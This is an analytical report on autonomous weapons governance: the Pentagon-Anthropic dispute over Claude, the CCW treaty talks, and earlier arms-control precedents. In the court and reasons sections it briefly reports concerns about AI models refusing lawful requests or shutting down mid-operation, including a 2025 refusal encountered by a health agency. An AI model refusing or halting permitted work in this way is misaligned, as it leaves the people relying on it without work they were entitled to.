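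The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS puts the 2027 budget request associated with the group at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Congress may grant less, and much of the money could go to drones that people steer. It is also unclear how much of the money the new command would control.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the work of an army or a navy, such as buying equipment. The 2023 directive makes the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for submitting weapons for review. A revised version would need to add the new command to that list. It should also define what counts as an "urgent" need, because a command ordered to move quickly will often consider its needs urgent.

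### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with other programs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes how the dispute developed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

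These terms permitted many uses of Claude in combat. Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

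In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

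Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to switch, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum had justified the designation, sent Anthropic new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

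### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. One law covers sensitive Pentagon information systems. Anthropic took that label, along with Trump's ban and the ban on contractors, to Lin's court in San Francisco. The other is a 2018 law on supply-chain security in government purchasing, and that case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April three judges there refused to suspend the label while they considered it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. (The Pentagon now also calls itself the Department of War.)

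On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet that definition. The ruling also blocked Trump's ban and the ban on contractors.

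On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk covered by the 2018 law.

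The September ruling did not overturn Lin's, because appeals from San Francisco go to a different court and the D.C. Circuit was examining a different order. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it cannot forbid other agencies to use Claude or stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. For Anthropic's military sales this is close to a complete loss, since one valid label is enough to exclude the company. Both courts agree that the Pentagon need not buy from Anthropic, though they disagree about whether the government was retaliating. Neither had to rule on whether AI is fit to choose targets.

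On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that unless the court rehears the case, American firms risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

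### The reasons on each side

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mostly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. The company objected to surveillance partly because it thought the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

The Pentagon's answer was mostly about authority. Hegseth said that its other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. That would be a bad arrangement in the middle of a battle, and elected leaders have a much better claim than a company's managers to decide how a country fights. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues similarly in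 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders can't be sure of having software a mission depends on if the company that supplies it keeps control over lawful uses.

The evidence for that uncertainty is weaker than the argument for it. An installed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A model can still refuse a request because of how its developers built it, and a federal health agency ran into this in 2025 with the commercial version of Claude. But a contract that permits all lawful uses would not stop a model from refusing, and the Pentagon can test for refusals before it installs a model.

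At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is fair, but it applies to Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic also gives much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

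The Pentagon and Anthropic held similar positions on the weapons. In February a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", as WFMD reported. If that was true, Anthropic's clause would not have ruled out any weapon the Pentagon wanted at the time. Their dispute was over who could change the policy later.

### Whether a refusal stops anything

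OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Pentagon had asked other AI companies to accept "all lawful purposes" too, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hegseth's January order also applied to every supplier, so those that signed afterwards presumably accepted that phrase or something close to it. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI. It is hard to judge how much the layer would prevent without seeing the full terms.

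The evidence suggests that Anthropic's refusal moved the contract to another company. It could hardly have stopped autonomous drones, since the V2U reportedly finds its targets with a small image detector that anyone can download and no language model company can withhold. The refusal matters more for software that directs many weapons at once, because a capable general model might do the planning.

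A supplier has leverage when its product is hard to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it, and by April other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. If every leading company had kept the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or build its own. But each company that refuses the Pentagon's terms gives its rivals a reason to agree to those terms.

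NSPM-11 gives suppliers more to lose if they insist on limits to how their AI is used. It requires agencies to buy from several suppliers and to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which a mission depends. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The next supplier with doubts will probably have to raise them before it signs, when the Pentagon can most easily choose another company.

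Anthropic's clause and the directive would have overlapped. A weapon that used Claude to choose targets would normally need review by senior officials, who could reject it as unreliable, the same objection Anthropic raised. The clause adds little for someone who trusts that review, but it is a second safeguard if officials waive the review or decide that targeting software isn't a weapon and never review it.

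| Limit | Whom it binds | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review under the directive | The armed forces, for weapons that are not exempt | The deputy secretary for one weapon, or the secretary by revising the directive |
| Testing and human judgment rules | The armed forces | The secretary, by revising the directive |
| NSPM-11's rules for suppliers | National security agencies | The president, or agency heads through limited exceptions |
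| Anthropic's terms | Users of Claude under contract | Anthropic, while the Pentagon can avoid them by changing supplier |
| Duties to report to Congress | The defence secretary | Congress |

The reporting duties are the only limits in the table that neither the Pentagon nor a company can remove, but all they require is disclosure. Senators from both parties have proposed going further. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the armed forces from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, before the September deadline for the directive.

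Draft legislation published in June by a member of the U.S. Senate (2026) would put the human judgment standard into law, so a defence secretary could no longer delete it. The bill doesn't define the standard any better than the directive does, but it includes a more concrete duty for personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon the armed forces deploy. Read literally, that would rule out the hunter drone without a radio link, which the present directive allows three officials to approve.

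## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

A treaty would be harder to undo than the American limits, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive and an army can change its software supplier. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning possible contents for an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. At a Review Conference from 16 to 21 November, the parties gave the group two more years to turn the elements into a draft, but still did not decide whether the agreement would be legally binding.

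### One objection is enough

The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. A party can let a text through without liking it. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey says it is ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It adds that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

The rule favours states that are content with the present law, because they lose nothing if the talks collapse. States that want new rules could lose years of work, so they have more reason to give way as the deadline approaches. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that some delegations would not accept the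 word "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and that "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria complained a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Which weapons the elements cover

After a decade of trying, the group did agree on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. It is a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

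In den Bosch stated for the record that the definition applies to systems based on what they can do, not what their makers designed them to do. On that reading, it probably covers Phalanx, which fires at missiles but has killed people with debris. Lundgren and Wood think this makes the definition far too broad. But it has one clear advantage over the Pentagon's directive: it covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if nobody intends to use that mode.

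A second sentence in the definition deals with weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group that the people planning the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target and the weapon selects which members to attack, the weapon stays within the definition. A CBU-105 dropped on a column the crew has seen would probably fall outside the definition, while the same bomb dropped where the crew only expects vehicles would fall inside it. This fits poorly with a test based on what a weapon can do, since the same bomb can be used either way. Lawyers will have to work out how to read the two sentences together, as the chair wanted.

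Aurel Sari raises another difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network where any of several sensors might supply a target, it may be impossible to say in advance which sensors belong to the weapon. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. But the looser wording also covers a targeting program that sends coordinates to a drone that selects nothing itself, which narrower wording could miss.

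### Limits without numbers

The first tier of the elements forbids one set of weapons and uses, and the second restricts everything else. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes both tiers as they stood in the July draft. The main prohibition was on using a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. This mostly restates the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it rules out the excuse that nobody knew what the software would do.

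The restrictions matter more for speed and number. Under the draft, users must be able to limit an operation's target types, duration, area and scale. The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. None of these limits is numerical. In another United Nations transcript, from the final week, the ICRC pointed out that the text set no maximum area or time and that the measures reflected what armed forces already do.

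Suppose two commanders send a weapon to search the 5 square km of farmland in the earlier example, one for a single pass and the other for nine hours. Both have limited the duration, but at the invented error rate used there, the first would expect one wrong attack and the second 55. If each also had to set a maximum number of strikes, and chose three, the second could make at most three mistakes. An earlier draft mentioned the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for those words to be restored. Others thought "scale" already covered this. It would be a pity to lose the words, but the chair's account of the revisions on 3 September does not mention restoring them.

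Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. The ICRC held that every autonomous weapon needed all of them, though the details could vary. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional.

States argued more sharply over the power to stop an attack. One proposal would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. This is right for a missile salvo, as the Phalanx figures show, but it is a poor reason to drop the requirement for a drone that circles over a road for an hour. A rule could easily treat the two differently, for instance by requiring a working veto unless a threat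 leaves too little time to use one.

Instead the group looked for general wording that covered both. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous control of the weapon, and the group changed it to "control and human judgment". Italy described the result as control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Choosing a target profile before launch could presumably count as indirect control. Turkey recorded its understanding that no one has to control a weapon directly and constantly in every phase of its use.

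The July draft required a weapon's functions for finding, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. States would have to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions. Like the Pentagon's directive, the draft set no pass mark, so each state would judge for itself whether a detector that works well near the trenches is good enough to use on a supply road. After the report's adoption, France listed the technical details of testing among the matters that still needed work.

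### Three approaches to machine learning

The elements do not single out machine learning. An earlier draft would have prevented changes to a weapon system without meaningful human control, according to a briefing by the British organisation Article 36 (2025). According to France, the adopted report's gaps include limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters and legal reviews of modified weapons. The kind of learning that most worries lawyers is therefore among the issues the group left for later.

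The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain would almost certainly rule out any weapon that keeps learning after activation. Its effect on a weapon whose model is frozen before use depends on what counts as an explanation. If engineers must be able to state why a network labelled a particular truck as a tank, hardly any learned target recognition would pass. If they need only show how often the network errs in the kind of terrain where it will be used, a well-tested network could pass, at least against an enemy that did not change its camouflage. The second reading seems more workable, but it relies heavily on tests whose results the enemy has a strong incentive to make unreliable.

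In September the chair softened a related clause in the elements on the ground that understanding is difficult to ensure. The revised wording is "can be understood", which a developer might satisfy with a technical file that no commander has read.

China would ban much less. Its main papers for the expert group, from 2018 and 2022, describe a category of unacceptable weapons with five features. Such a weapon is lethal, works without human control during its whole mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and evolves by learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected.

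China would ban only weapons that have all five features, which is one of 32 possible combinations, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a stop button. It is hard to see why any army would want such a weapon, and the fourth feature alone would make it unlawful today. Including evolution as a required feature narrows the ban, even though it looks like a strict rule for machine learning.

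Lundgren and Wood criticise states that seem to define autonomous weapons so as to exclude their own. Their example is Britain, which in 2017 defined autonomous systems as those able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and then declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons. China's category is open to the same suspicion. China would deserve more credit if it proposed a separate ban on self-evolving weapons, since many other states might well agree to one.

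The United States prefers voluntary practices to new prohibitions. In September its delegation wanted to spell out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures states should take to comply, and when they should review modified systems. It also suggested that states voluntarily share how they do this. One argument for voluntary practices is that they can be detailed and can change when the software does, whereas a treaty clause about neural networks might be out of date before it entered into force. However, states are not legally bound to follow voluntary practices.

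The table shows what each approach would add to existing law, which would still apply in every case.

| Weapon | ICRC's proposal | China's category | US approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, firing at missiles | Allowed, if supervised and clear of civilians | Allowed, because the crew can stop it | Allowed |
| CBU-105 against tanks on empty ground | Allowed within set limits | Allowed, because it does not evolve | Allowed |
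| Drone with a frozen detector and no radio link, hunting tanks | Uncertain, depending on what counts as an explanation | Allowed, because it does not evolve | Allowed if it passes a legal review |
| The same drone, hunting people | Banned | Allowed, because it does not evolve | No new ban |
| Drone that keeps learning after launch | Almost certainly banned | Banned only if it has the other four features | No new ban |

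The CBU-105 is already illegal for members of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, whatever happens in Geneva. If a pilot picks the drone's target and the software only follows it, the ICRC does not count the drone as an autonomous weapon, so its proposed rules would not apply.

The fourth row shows the largest practical difference. The ICRC asked the group to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the others to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects whose use can change, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians by noon. The December 2025 draft still contained this limit, but it had been removed by July. Restoring it would do more to keep drones from attacking farmers' vehicles than most of the wording about judgement and control, because an officer can check before launch whether the limit is met.

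### The November decision

Supporters of a treaty had many states behind them when the Review Conference opened. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later over 70 states took this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a larger count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes those 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

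Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots thought the decision was diluted.

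Thöni has a point, because the group now has to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But leaving the form open until the end will affect the drafting. A government that would accept a strict cap on strikes as good practice may resist it if it could later become law. Supporters may give up strict clauses in the hope of a binding form and then fail to get it.

The positions before and during the conference were further apart than a simple vote for or against a treaty would suggest.

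**Russia** sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It holds that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons may reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. It welcomed the expert group's report and wants the talks to continue only in the CCW, where it has a veto.

In November the United States favoured non-binding norms over a treaty. It had earlier asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. These requests could be a way to delay, but some of the questions it lists, such as when a retrained model needs a new review, do need experts.

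**China** supports "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked in September for a mandate acceptable to all, two positions that commit it to very little.

Ukraine is in the most awkward position of these countries. Its official policy of keeping a human in the loop is already hard to reconcile with its drone tests. A treaty without Russia would restrict only one side in the war. A binding agreement that included Russia could help Ukraine, but only if Russia obeyed it.

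**The main European states** take different positions. France was willing to negotiate a future instrument but would also accept a weaker mandate that everyone could support. Britain stressed broad support and did not ask for a binding treaty. Italy had hoped for more from the expert group but valued what it got. Germany joined Belgium, France and Singapore in a working paper on possible ways forward. Austria went furthest, wanting a negotiating mandate at once and arguing that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

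In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol within the CCW. South Africa also wanted the protocol there, and warned in September against splitting the talks across several forums. India liked the agreed elements but wanted more time for deliberation and feared that rules might hold back legitimate research.

### Ways round a veto

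Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN must call a conference to consider it. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had accepted the elements as a basis for negotiation by August, so supporters could just reach a majority if all of them also backed this more confrontational step. Panama suggested exploring the option. But CCW conferences have adopted their protocols by consensus, so even if Article 8 started negotiations, a single state could still block their outcome.

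The other route is a treaty negotiated outside the convention. Willing states can write one at a conference of their own, as they did for cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly can start negotiations. The Assembly decides by vote, and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, considers the subject each autumn. So far the Assembly has left the work in Geneva. In a resolution from its 2025 session, it called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed, Le Poidevin reported.

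### A strict treaty or a wide one

The best case for a separate treaty starts with the clauses that states could agree on without Russia or the United States. They could ban weapons that target people, restrict other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and require a maximum number of strikes for each launch. The consensus talks have so far removed these clauses or never accepted them. The treaty would bind many countries that might otherwise buy cheap autonomous drones in ten years, including for their police. It might also put pressure on states that stay out, though it is disputed how far earlier treaties did this. And it would come sooner, before armies have built their plans around the weapons.

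However, the states most likely to stay outside a treaty include those whose weapons have caused most of the present concern. A ban that Russia never signs would not restrict its V2U drone. The members nearest Russia would also be the most likely to leave, just as several European states recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

The best argument for a weaker text with wider support is that it would apply to the armies that build these weapons. A rule that makes a major power test its drones a little better could prevent more attacks on the wrong targets than a perfect ban in countries that have no such weapons. Officers and lawyers also use agreed texts in training and weapon reviews, even when the texts aren't binding. Continued talks would give American, Chinese and Russian experts a reason to compare how they test machine-learning software, which they might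 not do elsewhere.

A rough calculation shows what the choice turns on. Let s be the share of the world's autonomous weapons that a rule covers, and e the share of wrong attacks by those weapons that it prevents. If every weapon makes about the same number of wrong attacks, the overall reduction is

R = s × e

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict treaty covers 10 per cent of the weapons and prevents 80 per cent of their wrong attacks. The total number of wrong attacks falls by 8 per cent. A consensus text that covers 90 per cent of the weapons would have to prevent about 9 per cent of their wrong attacks to do as well. A text that only repeats existing law, and that each state interprets for itself, might not reach even that low figure and might prevent none. The strict treaty's share of the weapons could grow if more states joined, or shrink if frightened members left.

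So the wider text is worth having only if it changes what some major army does. The present elements hardly do that, since the ICRC itself accepts that the measures of control reflect existing practice. States might change practice, and still have some chance of consensus, by agreeing that a commander must set a maximum area, duration and number of strikes before each launch and keep a record of all three. Each state would choose its own figures, so Russia could hardly object that the rule took away its right to decide how to exercise control. An army that now sends out drones with no limit on strikes would have to choose one, and investigators could compare the recorded limits with what the drones did. They would still need access to those records, and Turkey has already put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

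Supporters don't need to choose between the two routes yet. They can use 2027 and 2028 to press for limits of this kind in Geneva while drafting a stricter treaty among themselves, and a credible threat to leave might improve the consensus text. Waiting beyond 2028 would be much harder to justify. If the draft by then would not require any major power to change a weapon or an order, supporters would lose little by taking the stricter treaty elsewhere, and Russia and the United States could still join it later.

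## Earlier limits on submarines, landmines and blinding lasers

A treaty without Russia or the United States would work only if its members kept to limits that a likely enemy ignored. Earlier limits on weapons have a mixed record. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink a merchant ship before its crew was safe, but the rule was collapsing within months of the outbreak of war in 1939. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines lasted much longer, but five of its members near Russia have now left. A 1995 ban on lasers built to blind people has largely held.

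### Submarines and the duty to save crews

By long custom, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only after getting the crew to safety. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, explain that this custom suited cruisers but not submarines, which depend on staying hidden. A merchant ship could ram a surfaced submarine or sink it with a small gun, and the submarine had no room for another ship's crew.

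The problem had already arisen in the First World War, though German submarines mostly followed the custom at first. In February 1915, in reply to a British blockade, Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because it thought submarines could not follow the old rules in practice. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 passengers.

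Governments wrote the custom into new agreements anyway. Britain wanted to abolish submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 repeated the old rule. The article had no time limit, so it outlived the rest of the treaty, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*. In November 1936 governments restated it in a separate protocol. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting passengers, crew and the ship's papers in a safe place, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists Britain, the United States and Japan as signing on 6 November and Germany as joining on 23 November, so all four had accepted the rule before they went to war with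 one another.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September 1939 | Hitler orders German submarines to warn merchant ships, as the law requires |
| 21 September | Germany orders attacks on all ships that sail without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 1 October | Britain announces that its merchant ships have orders to ram submarines if possible |
| 17 October | Germany orders attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships |
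| 18 January 1940 | Germany allows its submarines to sink most ships without warning near enemy coasts, wherever it can pretend that a mine was responsible |
| 8 May | Britain announces that it will sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway |
| 7 December 1941 | The United States orders unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan |

Most of these dates come from the Nuremberg judgment on Karl Dönitz, the commander of the German submarines, which the history website PHDN reproduces. The prosecution dated unrestricted warfare from the first day of the war, but the judges described a slower collapse of the limits, in which each side gave the other reasons to go further. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. The British saw this as self-defence, but to a submarine captain it meant that a merchant ship could call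 in a destroyer. It is hard to say who moved first, because the German order of 21 September came before the British announcement about ramming, but Britain's instructions to its merchant fleet dated from 1938.

The judges did not convict Dönitz for attacking armed British merchant ships, but they found that sinking neutral ships in the declared zones and ordering crews not to rescue survivors both broke the protocol. They wrote that a captain who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship go. They did not count these breaches in his sentence, citing the British order for the Skagerrak and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

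The American decision owed little to anything Japanese submarines had done. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the naval officer Joel Holwitt, reports that Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, issued the order at 5.52 p.m. Washington time on the day of Pearl Harbor. That was about four and a half hours after the attack began. Holland's review of the book, also titled *Execute Against Japan*, adds that the admiral commanding in Asia had already given a similar order after two hours, without consulting anyone.

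Senior officers had been planning this for years. In 1919 a panel of American submarine officers called Japan the most probable enemy and saw no quicker way to defeat it than cutting its sea routes. In 1935 a lieutenant named Hyman Rickover argued in a naval journal that navies would have to abandon the rule whatever the law said. The United States disregarded the protocol without waiting to see whether Japan would observe it, because complying would have ruled out the most useful thing American submarines could do.

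This is a warning for anyone drafting rules on human control. If a treaty required a person to be able to stop every shot, a ship's crew under missile attack would face the same choice as a submarine captain on the surface, and would probably ignore the rule too. Once crews were used to ignoring it at sea, they might also ignore it where it made sense, such as for a drone circling over a road.

### The landmine ban and the states that left it

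Only 14 states supported a ban on landmines at the CCW's 1995 conference, so campaigners and willing governments pursued one outside the CCW. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines that a person sets off, but permits anti-vehicle mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

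The five countries that have left the treaty joined it between 2003 and 2012. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, they said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April.

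Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that five countries gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025 that they would leave the treaty, which makes a departing state wait six months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Lithuania was to begin in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland (Brussels Signal, 2025).

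Ukraine could not leave in this way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. In late June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would withdraw, and said that Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines "with extreme cynicism" (The Washington Times (2025)). In July Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. At their meeting that December, the members replied that the treaty allows no suspension and that Ukraine's duties continue. Ukraine still maintains that it has suspended them.

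The clause against leaving in wartime has therefore kept Ukraine formally in the treaty without determining what its army does. The clause may also have led Ukraine's neighbours to withdraw sooner. A government that fears an invasion has good reason to give notice early, since it can't leave once the fighting starts.

Lithuania also became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Its government argued that it could not give up a useful means of defence when Russia was using such weapons in Ukraine.

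The five countries that left the landmine treaty in 2025 did so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made them think a war of their own was more likely and showed them how useful mines could be in one. Russia's absence from the treaty cannot alone explain the timing, because Russia had never joined, and by 2022 the five had kept to the ban for roughly 9 to 19 years anyway. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, as have 160 other members, though for many of them staying carries little risk because nobody is likely to invade.

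The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has reduced the number of landmines. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states have destroyed or given up more than 53 million since 1997. The treaty has also influenced countries that never joined, at least for a time. The United States pledged in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea. But in a memo of 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits, a change that required no vote or notice period.

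Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals can hardly have contributed, because the earliest took effect four days before the end of the year. Any harm from mines these countries lay would come later and depend on where they put them and whether the mines switch themselves off.

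The landmine ban still gives its members some protection because it covers production and stockpiles as well as use. A country that leaves has to build factories or find a supplier before it can lay a mine, and its neighbours can watch it do so. Submarine captains in 1939, by contrast, already had everything they needed to break the submarine rules, and an army that has agreed not to use its drones' autonomous mode would be in much the same position.

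### Why blinding lasers stayed off the battlefield

In the early 1990s, laser technology was close to producing weapons that could permanently blind soldiers. The CCW's members adopted a protocol against them in 1995, before any army depended on them. It bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind someone not using magnifying optics. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol. Scharre and Lamberth report that no military has fielded such a weapon, although many could build one.

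The ban's narrow wording explains much of this. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they can use dazzlers, which blind a person briefly without lasting harm. A commander who wants to stop a driver at a checkpoint therefore loses very little by obeying. The ban is also easy to state, and most people find the injury repellent, though Scharre and Lamberth remark that it isn't obvious why blinding an enemy is worse than killing one.

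This is weak evidence that restraint can last when an enemy rejects it, because no army has tested the ban by blinding its opponents on a large scale. No one can tell how much of the restraint comes from the law either, since armies that already had rifles and dazzlers might never have bought many blinding lasers even without a ban.

The laser ban's wording would also be hard to copy for autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on a new technology works better if it is based on a weapon's intended purpose than on technical details that may soon change. That approach works for a laser because it does only what its designers built it to do. But a software update can change the purpose of a drone with a dormant autonomous mode, so a test of intent would allow the drone, as the Pentagon's directive may already do.

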